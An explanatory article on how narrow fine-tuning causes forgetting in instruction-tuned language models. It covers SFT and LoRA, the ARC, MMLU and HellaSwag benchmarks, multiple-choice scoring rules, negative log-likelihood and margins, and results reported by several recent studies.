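# Forgetting after fine-tuning in instruction-tuned language models, measured by accuracy and by likelihood

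## Fine-tuning, forgetting and multiple-choice tests

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data, usually on a much smaller dataset and for a more specific purpose. Companies and researchers fine-tune language models to write in a house style, call software tools or work in a specialist field. Even when fine-tuning succeeds at its task, it can damage abilities that the new data didn't cover. Researchers call this forgetting, and they usually check for it by comparing the model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests before and after fine-tuning.

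### Pretraining, instruction tuning and narrow fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its outputs) until it predicts the next token well across a vast collection of text. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge, but it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore continue with instruction tuning, training the model on prompts paired with good responses. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) describes a further phase in which the model also learns from responses that people rejected.

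Narrow fine-tuning comes after all this and uses data from one task, domain or style. The starting model is the model just before this step, usually an instruction-tuned one. This step can take very little compute. In one experiment, Hamdan and Yuret trained Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 6,615 school science questions paired with their correct answers. The training took about five minutes on a single graphics card.

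Instruction tuning and narrow fine-tuning often share one method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to give high probability to fixed example responses. For a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and responses $y$, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the response, and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before it. Each term is the negative log-likelihood of one token, given the prompt and the correct response so far. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the terms are 0.223, 0.693 and 1.386. Their sum is 2.303, the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, which is the product of the three probabilities. The sum usually excludes the prompt's tokens.

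The loss penalizes any wording other than the example's. At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $p - 1$ for the token in the example and $p$ for every other token, where $p$ is that token's probability. A training step therefore pushes the logit of the example's token up and all the others down, including those of synonyms that would have served just as well. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) object that the loss treats every alternative response as wrong, when a demonstration shows only that one response is right.

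Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people train a small addition to it instead. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ with $d_2$ rows and $d_1$ columns, then adds a vector $b$. LoRA freezes both and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$x_{\text{out}} = (W + \gamma BA)\,x_{\text{in}} + b$$

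$B$ has $d_2$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_1$ columns, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together hold $r(d_1 + d_2)$ numbers. With $d_1 = d_2 = 4{,}096$ and a rank $r$ of 16, that is 131,072 trainable numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million in $W$. The added term acts on every input that passes through the layer, so its effect is not confined to the new task. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that models trained with LoRA still forget.

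### Forgetting

The problem is much older than language models. Kalajdzievski traces it to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990), who worked with early neural networks. When a network that had learned one task was then trained on another, its performance on the first collapsed, an effect still called "catastrophic forgetting".

Forgetting can happen because the same weights support many abilities, while the SFT loss includes terms only for the new dataset. If a change to the weights lowers the loss on customer-service dialogues but makes the model worse at chemistry, the SFT loss does not penalize the damage.

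In a language model, forgetting is any decline, after further training, in something the starting model could do, and retention is how much of its general ability remains. Both terms apply whether the training has removed the ability from the weights or only suppressed it. Observed losses range from negligible to severe, depending on the model, the data and the training method.

### ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag

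To measure retention one needs questions that have little to do with the fine-tuning data, and three public tests have long supplied them.

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) holds 7,787 science questions from school examinations for pupils of roughly 8 to 13, nearly all with four options. Its creators, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, sorted the questions by running two simple programs on them. One searched a large web corpus for a sentence that stated the answer outright. The other picked the option whose words most often occur near the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 the Easy set. One Challenge question concerns what a person can learn about a mineral by sight alone, with luster, mass, weight and hardness as the options. Luster is correct, but "mineral" and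 "hardness" turn up together so often that word statistics point the wrong way. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge normally refers to its 1,172 test questions, so a single question is worth about 0.085 percentage points. (The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the source of the ARC-AGI puzzles, is a different test with the same initials. Kalajdzievski's paper mixes up the two names.)

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is broader and harder. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled 15,908 four-option questions, 14,079 of them in the test set, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. A typical biology question is about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The correct answer is a family of transport proteins, and a tempting wrong answer is that glucose can enter only when insulin is present. Crowd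 workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday events. Each of its 70,000 items gives the start of a passage from a video caption or how-to article, followed by four possible endings. In one item, a woman is outdoors chasing a dog that she wants to bathe, and in the correct ending she gets the dog wet and it escapes again. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, used a language model to write the wrong endings. They then trained a classifier to tell real endings from generated ones, replaced the generated endings that it identified easily, and repeated the cycle. Human raters removed any wrong ending that seemed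 realistic. People scored 95.6% on the finished test, and BERT-Large, the best model tested, scored 47.3%. The validation and test sets have about 10,000 items each.

These tests have since become too easy for leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and can no longer be distinguished statistically. Of the 60 language-model tests they examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), MMLU was the dominant general test through 2023, before frontier models consistently scored above 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no developer-reported MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though a developer may omit a test for reasons other than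 saturation. Researchers now compare frontier models on harder replacements such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes as responses to tests that had become too easy.

The old tests are still used for smaller open models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), for example, includes ARC-Challenge and MMLU. But the tests' main remaining use is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues did this with MMLU, HellaSwag and three other tests on four open Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 65% and 75% on MMLU and between 73% and 80% on HellaSwag, which left plenty of room to fall. Saturation also matters less for this purpose, because a ceiling hides further improvement and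 these checks are meant to detect decline. They also compare a model with its earlier version rather than with a rival.

### Scoring a multiple-choice item

Evaluation software can read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question from its probabilities, without having the model write anything, and can do so in more than one way. Much of the research on open models uses the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source library from the non-profit EleutherAI. The library's *Prompt Formats* shows one question in several layouts, two of which use only probabilities.

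In letter scoring, the prompt contains the question and the lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The software compares the probabilities that the next token is A, B, C or D and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU this way, with up to five solved examples at the top of the prompt to establish the pattern.

In answer-text scoring, the prompt contains the question and no list of options. The software appends each option's full text in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

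$$s_i = \sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|} \log p_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid x, a_{i,<t})$$

The option $a_i$ with the highest sum is taken as the model's answer, and the Harness reports the resulting accuracy as acc. Every extra token adds another negative number to the sum, so longer options tend to score lower. A second score, acc_norm, is the accuracy when each sum is divided by the option's length in characters before the options are compared, as the LM Evaluation Harness' *Metrics* defines it.

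The mineral question shows how far these rules can disagree. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the text | Characters | Log-probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. luster (correct) | 0.55 | −2.4 | 6 | −0.40 |
| B. mass | 0.15 | −2.0 | 4 | −0.50 |
| C. weight | 0.05 | −3.0 | 6 | −0.50 |
| D. hardness | 0.15 | −3.6 | 8 | −0.45 |

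Scoring by answer letter selects "luster". Summing the log-probabilities of each option's tokens selects "mass", the shortest option, so the item is marked wrong. Dividing each sum by the option's length makes "luster" the top choice again.

The unit of length also affects the score. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains that the Harness does not divide by the number of tokens because two models that give every text the same probability, but split it into tokens differently, would then get different scores. That article defines acc_norm by bytes, while the current documentation uses characters and lists a separate acc_bytes. Byte and character counts are the same for plain English text but differ for accented letters or Chinese.

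Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. He proposes a rule that estimates each option's probability under an explicit assumption about answer length, and reports that it shows less length bias than acc or acc_norm.

Scoring details matter when comparing two published numbers. In 2023 users of a public ranking noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU than its developers had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring code. On the same questions, the model scored 63.6% when the software compared letters and 48.8% when it compared each letter followed by the full answer text. LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B under letter scoring but lost to it under the other method. The Harness has since adopted letter scoring for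 MMLU, but a before-and-after check still needs the same prompt, solved examples and scoring rule in both runs. Otherwise, the difference between them may have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.

The alternative is to let the model write and then grade the text. The prompt may ask for a closing sentence that names a letter, which a program extracts and compares with the key. This is closer to how people use a model, and it lets the model reason before answering. But it also introduces failures that have little to do with knowledge. If the most probable next token is a stray word, but the correct letter is more probable than the three wrong letters, letter scoring marks the item correct and text grading marks it wrong. The program can also fail to extract an answer in an unexpected format. The EngGPT2 comparison applied both a strict and a flexible extraction rule to its reasoning runs on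 ARC because the outputs were so wordy. Text grading also records only whether the answer was right, not how probable the correct answer was.

### The negative log-likelihood of the correct answer

That probability is available whenever the software scores by log-probabilities, and it carries more information than the final choice. The standard way to report it is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer:

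$$\text{NLL} = -\ln p(\text{correct answer})$$

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better, and a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 scores zero. A probability of 0.9 gives an NLL of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693 and 0.1 gives 2.303. Because the scale is logarithmic, halving the probability always adds 0.693, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01. The score for a whole test is the average NLL over its items. If that average rises by 0.1, the geometric mean probability of the correct answer has fallen by about 10%. NLL is also the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss for a single example, applied here to a test question instead of a training example.

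Each NLL should be labelled with the kind of probability used to compute it, because NLLs computed from different kinds are valid but not comparable. In the mineral example, the correct letter has a probability of 0.55 and an NLL of 0.598. The four letters have a total probability of only 0.90, with the rest on other tokens. Rescaling the four probabilities to sum to one gives the correct letter an option-normalised probability of 0.61 and an NLL of 0.49. The text "luster" has an NLL of 2.4 because the model spreads its probability over every string that might follow the question.

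The LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics* explains that the Harness reports only acc and acc_norm for multiple-choice tasks by default. It can also output the log-probability of the correct answer on request. This is worth recording because accuracy counts an item as correct whether the right answer has a probability of 0.9 or 0.4, as long as no wrong option ranks higher. Commercial services do not always expose log-probabilities, which is one reason they are mostly measured on open models.

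## How much general ability narrow fine-tuning removes

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo and colleagues, 2023) was one of the early measurements of forgetting in modern language models. Luo and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion weights on a series of tasks and found that forgetting grew with model size. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, reported the MMLU loss in that work as about 10%. Two papers from 2024 compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Biderman and colleagues, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama 2 on code and mathematics. LoRA learned less of the new material than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's other abilities. Shuttleworth and colleagues, in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*,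 found that the two methods change the weights differently even when they do equally well on the new task. LoRA tends to add strong new directions to the weight matrices. They called these directions intruder dimensions and linked them to forgetting.

In later work, forgetting does not reliably grow with model size. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models usually forget less, while *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent relation. LoRA also does not always keep forgetting small. In two recent experiments with it, accuracy on general multiple-choice questions fell by between 2.6 and 29 percentage points.

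### Large and small losses with the same method

The 29-point loss comes from *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent that calls software tools usually receives a description of every tool in its prompt. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues tried to teach the tools to the model instead. They trained Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B, two instruction-tuned models with about 4 billion active weights each, on 1,741 examples involving 23 tools for managing industrial equipment. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. After training, both models planned tool calls better with no tool descriptions in the prompt than the original Gemma did with every description included.

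To test how much general ability remained, each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions: 40 from MMLU, 30 from ARC-Challenge and 30 from HellaSwag. The models wrote out their reasoning, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged their final answers. After fine-tuning, Gemma's accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, and Qwen3's from 75% to 46%. Gemma missed 21 questions that it had previously answered correctly, and correctly answered only 4 that it had previously missed.

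The test has only 100 questions, but that is enough to establish that Gemma got worse. If each changed answer had been equally likely to become right or wrong, a split as uneven as 21 to 4 would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. The size of the drop is much less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 26 points. Smaller differences on this test are weak evidence. Gemma scored 69% when trained with a LoRA rank of 8 and 67% with a rank of 32, which Shemla and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between retention and planning quality, but the difference in retention is only two questions, with one training run per setting. Storing the original Gemma at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision moved its score by three questions, from 84% to 87%, which also rules out reduced precision as the cause of the 17-point drop.

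*LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. Chargeishvili used QLoRA to teach Qwen3-8B to write programs in Form, a symbolic algebra language that particle physicists use. The starting model solved none of the 664 tasks in the main test, and the fine-tuned model solved 97.7%. MMLU accuracy fell from 76.5% to 73.9% over 9,183 questions, a net loss of about 240 correct answers. With that many questions, the drop is too large to be sampling error. (The paper calls these 9,183 questions the full test set, but the full set has 14,079.)

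Two other checks were too small to reveal much. On 200 school mathematics word problems from GSM8K, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%, a difference of three problems. On HumanEval's 164 short programming tasks, it fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, a difference of one task.

Chargeishvili credits QLoRA with preventing catastrophic forgetting. But the tool-use models were also fine-tuned with QLoRA and lost roughly six to eleven times as many points, so something else must account for at least part of the difference.

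### Different tests, different verdicts

How much ability a model appears to lose can depend as much on the test as on the training. In *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds*, Mai (2025) used QLoRA to train Llama 3.2 1B on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and written responses. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 33.5% to 3.7%, while length-normalised accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 60.8% to 61.2%. Someone who ran only HellaSwag would have missed the loss.

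HellaSwag only compares the probabilities of given endings, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution and reach the right number. If training shortens responses or changes their format, the GSM8K score can collapse while the HellaSwag score stays the same. The drop in GSM8K therefore shows that the model stopped producing correct solutions on this test, which is a serious fault in itself, but not that it lost the underlying mathematics.

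Mai also reports that accuracy on MMLU's computer science questions fell from 47% to 34%, with a margin of about 5 points on each score. The paper calls these margins 95% confidence intervals, but they match one standard error for a test of 100 questions. The actual 95% intervals are nearly twice as wide, at about 37% to 57% before training and 25% to 43% after. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 13-point drop runs from just below zero to about 27 points. The model may well have got worse, but this subset is too small to establish that.

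Mai describes the starting model as pretrained only, but 33.5% on GSM8K is high for a base model of this size. A reader would want to confirm that both scores trace back to the same checkpoint before relying on the 30-point drop.

Test selection is also behind one of the largest average drops in recent work. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their starting models and found that scores for general capabilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average. Eight of the models specialised in mathematics and eight in coding, and these 16 were all popular downloads from Hugging Face. The researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals.

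That figure is the plain mean of 11 results on very different measures. The two largest drops come from the nutrition models. The share of their replies in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%, and the share of non-food messages they recognised as such fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. One of these models responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate. Without these two results, the average loss is 23.7 points, and several of the remaining nine concern formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three comment lines in a program. Losses were smaller, though still large, on tests closer to comprehension and reasoning. The coding models fell from 86.1% to 62.5% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and from 77.0% to 65.9% on ACPBench, a planning test.

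These models were also heavily retrained. The mathematics models' average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 11.3% to 56.0%. Someone adapting a model to a house style with a few thousand examples should not expect a 33-point loss to be typical.

### Counting the answers that change

In an accuracy difference, gains cancel losses. Harmon and colleagues argue that remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another, so they compare the two models item by item. They define forgetting, $F$, as the share of all test items that go from correct to incorrect, and backward transfer, $BT$, as the share that go from incorrect to correct. The change in accuracy is $BT - F$. For Gemma in the tool-use study, $F$ is 21% and $BT$ is 4%.

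Some of these changes are only lucky or unlucky guesses. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer to an item or guesses evenly among its $k$ options. Every lucky guess should then come with $k-1$ unlucky ones. If accuracy is $a$, the share of items that the model got right by luck is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. An item counts as forgotten by chance when the model guessed correctly before training and answered incorrectly afterwards, so the expected share of such items is

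$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

Chance-adjusted forgetting is what remains after subtracting this amount, with a floor of zero:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\ 0)$$

For Gemma, with accuracies of 0.84 and 0.67 and four options, $F_{\text{chance}}$ is $(0.16/3) \times 0.33$, or about 1.8%. Forgetting falls from 21% to 19.2%. The formula for chance gains gives the same number, so backward transfer falls from 4% to 2.2% and the net loss remains 17 points. (The paper's own worked example contains a slip. It has accuracy falling from 80% to 70% on a four-option test and reports that the correction reduces forgetting from 10% to about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

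The method also gives a maximum for forgetting, which is the share of items that the starting model knew rather than guessed, $(k a_{\text{pre}} - 1)/(k-1)$. For Gemma this maximum is 78.7%, and by this measure the model lost about a quarter of what it had known.

The correction needs only the two accuracies and the number of options, but its assumptions are rough. A model and its fine-tuned version probably share many tendencies, including which option they choose when guessing. Chance changes would then be rarer than the formula predicts, and the correction would subtract too much. Random sampling has the opposite effect, making chance changes more common and the correction too small. Harmon and colleagues had models write out their reasoning with some randomness in the choice of words, so a model might change some answers if the test were run again. Their result for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight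 model, suggests how large this effect may be. It showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer, although they believe its training left it largely unchanged.

They applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table gives chance-adjusted results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as percentages of test items.

| Type of training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
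|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
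| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Qwen2.5-Coder forgot 7.6% of the items, although its overall accuracy had a net fall of only about 1.4 points. Instruction tuning and reasoning training of base models brought more gains than losses, especially in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of this to the trained models following the test's instructions better, which allows the test to measure abilities they already had.

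The last row is the closest match to narrow fine-tuning, and it has the most forgetting in the table. Not all of it is lost knowledge, because Harmon and colleagues read individual responses and found that the Nemotron models often put the answer inside Python code, where the scoring program could miss it. Tang and colleagues found that a 14-billion-weight coding model from the same series lost 73.4 points on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. The 14-billion-weight version that Harmon and colleagues tested forgot 14.9% of their multiple-choice items. The reported damage can differ several-fold even between closely related models, depending on the task and how the answers are graded.

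Losses also varied by subject. Instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B led to 10.8% forgetting overall, but 5.9% in science and technology and 25.3% in culture. The culture category has only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so its result is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

Larger models usually forgot less. The s1.1 models, all trained to reason on a small dataset, forgot 7.7% of items at 7 billion weights, 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. Forgetting from instruction tuning in the Qwen2.5-Coder models also fell, from 13.0% at 3 billion weights to 8.4% at 32 billion. But when Qwen's developers continued pretraining on code, forgetting showed no clear trend with size. It was 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% at 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights.

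### Losses that knowledge tests miss

These multiple-choice tests all measure whether a model can still find the right answer. Thede and colleagues, most of them at Thomson Reuters, argue that this is too narrow for models that people use interactively. Their CapTrack framework adapts 28 existing benchmarks to cover three groups of capabilities. CAN covers what a model can do under ideal prompting, including knowledge, reasoning and robustness to other languages. WILL covers its default behaviour, such as when it refuses and how much detail it gives. HOW covers whether it carries out instructions reliably, for example by producing valid structured output or keeping to a commitment over several turns.

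CapTrack reports each result as a percentage change from the starting model's score. A fall of 13 percentage points, from 80 to 67, is therefore a change of about −16%.

A version of Qwen3-Next 80B trained on legal data scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. CapTrack measures multilingual robustness with mathematics problems and reading questions in languages other than English. Testing on only the first two benchmarks would have missed this loss. A law firm that works only in English might never notice it, but one with clients in several countries could find the model much worse than the one it replaced.

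Similar losses appeared across the wider study, which covered seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 4 to 80 billion weights. Thede and colleagues trained them on legal or medical material mixed with general examples. After SFT on the legal mixture, the Llama models' multilingual robustness fell by 29.4%, while their knowledge and skills score fell by only 4.3%. In multi-turn conversations, the ability to keep track of earlier instructions fell by 16.6% in the Llama models and 10.2% in the Gemma models.

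CapTrack's definition of forgetting includes some changes that a developer may want. The largest shifts included less formatting and shorter answers, with verbosity falling by 39.3% in the Gemma models and 35.8% in the Llama models. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are not always harmful. Legal training may improve a model by removing unnecessary words from its answers, so an average over all of CapTrack's measures is hard to interpret without seeing which ones changed. The separate scores are more useful because a developer can decide which ones matter for a given product.

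### What affects the size of the loss

The best evidence comes from experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed. CapTrack compares SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO) in this way. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the starting model.

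Thede and colleagues compared SFT and DPO using the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. SFT reduced capability scores by 12.66% on average, and DPO by 2.71%. DPO also caused less forgetting in the main experiments, where the researchers chose a separate learning rate for each method so that performance in the target field came out similar. They needed this second comparison because models trained with equal settings may not learn equally much, and a model that learns less may also forget less. DPO could also undo some of the damage from SFT. In the Llama models, SFT lowered instruction-following scores by 13.5%, and a round of DPO afterwards reduced that loss to 1.7%. However, DPO requires a rejected response for every prompt, so someone who has only good examples can't simply use it in place of SFT.

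Forgetting also depends on how far training moves the model. With the learning rate fixed, raising the LoRA rank improved performance on legal tasks but increased forgetting. Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off when they merged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Giving more weight to the original model reduced forgetting but lost some of the legal gains. This supports the finding of Biderman and colleagues that LoRA learns less and forgets less. A retention score should therefore always appear next to a score on the target task, because a model that has learned nothing will have perfect retention.

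The subject of the fine-tuning data seems to matter less than one might expect. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with an equal amount of Tulu 3, a general instruction and preference dataset, some capabilities suffered less and others more, with no consistent advantage. Their legal SFT mixture was already half general examples, but removing that half also had mixed effects. These results are evidence against the idea that a narrow subject alone explains forgetting, and against the idea that adding general data reliably prevents it. The heavy losses of the Nemotron coding models do seem to suggest that narrow data causes forgetting, and Harmon and colleagues offer this as a possible reason. However, they compared finished models whose developers had made many different choices, so they could not isolate the effect of the data.

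Forgetting differs by model family, but which family forgets more varies between studies. In CapTrack, SFT on legal data lowered the knowledge and skills score by 11.3% in the Gemma models and barely affected the Qwen models. In the tool-use study, Qwen3 lost 29 points and Gemma lost 17. This may be partly because LoRA at rank 32 trained 1.62% of Qwen3's weights and 0.63% of Gemma's, though Shemla and colleagues caution that the models also differ in architecture, tokenizer and pretraining. Larger models do not always forget less. Forgetting declined with size among the s1.1 models, but these came from one family and were trained on one small dataset. CapTrack applied the same training to three families and found no consistent effect of size.

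Comparisons between separate studies are weaker still, as the tool-use and Form experiments show. They used the same learning rate but differed in several other ways. The Form training was longer, with five passes through 4,633 examples against two passes through 1,741, which could be expected to do more damage. Other differences may have offset this: the Form model was about twice as large, its LoRA rank was 16 instead of 32, it processed 32 examples per update instead of 8, and almost a quarter of its data was questions and answers in plain English.

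The tests differed as well. Chargeishvili gave the model five solved examples before each MMLU question, while Shemla and colleagues asked for written reasoning and cut responses off at 512 tokens. A model that has just learned to write tool plans might reach that limit, or never give an answer letter, on a question it could have answered. Learning rate and the source of the training responses can also change how much accuracy is lost. No experiment has varied all these factors one at a time, so neither the 2.6-point nor the 29-point loss can be used to predict the result of a new training run.

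## Why accuracy can stay flat while correct answers become less likely

Most of the losses reported above are drops in accuracy, which falls only when answers change from right to wrong. Fine-tuning can greatly lower a correct answer's probability before the model's answer changes. Accuracy can also stay flat while many answers change, if the model gains about as many correct answers as it loses.

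### The margin

The margin of a multiple-choice item is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option. With $p_c$ for the probability of the correct option and $p_i$ for the others,

$$m = \ln p_c - \max_{i \neq c} \ln p_i$$

The item counts as correct when the margin is positive, however small. The NLL of the correct answer, $-\ln p_c$, changes whenever $p_c$ changes.

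Suppose a starting model gives the correct option a probability of 0.70 and each of three wrong options 0.10. After fine-tuning, it gives the correct option 0.40 and each wrong option 0.20.

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Each wrong option | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| NLL of the correct answer | 0.357 | 0.916 |
| Margin | 1.95 | 0.69 |
| Result | correct | correct |

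Accuracy does not change, although the item has lost almost two thirds of its margin.

When each option is a single token, the margin is the difference between two logits, because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. Further training flips the answer only if it raises one wrong option's logit, relative to the correct one's, by more than the margin. A relative rise of 1.0 would flip the fine-tuned model's answer but not the starting model's. The fine-tuned model's answer also flips if slightly more than 0.10 of probability moves from the correct option to one wrong option, whereas the starting model's answer would stay the same after a move of almost 0.30.

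If a second round of training reduced the margin by as much as the first, the correct option would have a probability of 0.16 and each wrong option 0.28. On a test made up entirely of such items, accuracy would stay the same after the first round and fall to zero after the second. Real tests contain items with many different margins, so accuracy on them falls more gradually.

*On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) derives two limits that the NLL puts on accuracy for a choice among $K$ options. If the option-normalised NLL is below $\ln 2$ (0.693), the correct option has more than half the probability and must rank first. If it is above $\ln K$ (1.386 for four options), the correct option has less than an equal share, so some other option must have a higher probability. Between these values, the item can be right or wrong. The average NLL on a four-option test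 could therefore rise almost to 1.386 with no loss of accuracy if every correct option kept slightly more than a quarter of the probability and the wrong options split the rest evenly.

The upper limit applies only to option-normalised probabilities. A correct letter with a raw probability of 0.007 has an NLL of almost 5, yet it still ranks first if the other letters have 0.001 each.

*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports a related pattern after real fine-tuning. LoRA training on Arabic made Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answer probabilities more spread out but did not shift them towards the correct answers, and accuracy barely improved. With only 100 questions per language, the experiment could easily have missed a small change in accuracy.

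### Two parts of the negative log-likelihood

Probability that leaves the correct option can go to the wrong options or to text outside the list. If $T$ is the total probability of the listed options, the NLL splits exactly into two terms:

$$-\ln p_c = -\ln T \;-\; \ln \frac{p_c}{T}$$

The first term grows when probability leaves the list. The second is the NLL of the option-normalised probability, and it grows when the correct option loses ground to the other options as a group. Two fine-tuned models can have the same NLL for quite different reasons:

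| | Starting model | Probability moves to wrong options | Probability leaves the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Each wrong option | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.057 |
| Total on the list, $T$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.571 |
| First term, $-\ln T$ | 0 | 0 | 0.560 |
| Second term, $-\ln(p_c/T)$ | 0.357 | 0.916 | 0.357 |
| NLL | 0.357 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Margin | 1.95 | 0.69 | 1.95 |

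In the last column, the model might have learned to begin its replies with a phrase instead of a letter. It distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones as well as before, so its accuracy is no closer to falling. The total NLL alone is not enough to tell this harmless case from the one in the middle column.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) found that the total probability of the answer options and accuracy depend on different parts of the prompt. On MMLU, listing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0% to 67% on average, but raised accuracy by only about 6 points, to 30%. Adding the question raised the total by 3 points and accuracy by 12. The list mainly helps a model answer in the right form, while the question helps it choose between the options.

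The first term is harder to interpret with answer-text scoring, because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021, *Surface Form Competition*). If the listed answer is "computer", any probability the model gives to "PC" leaves less for "computer". Fine-tuning that changes which words a model prefers can therefore raise the first term without any loss of knowledge.

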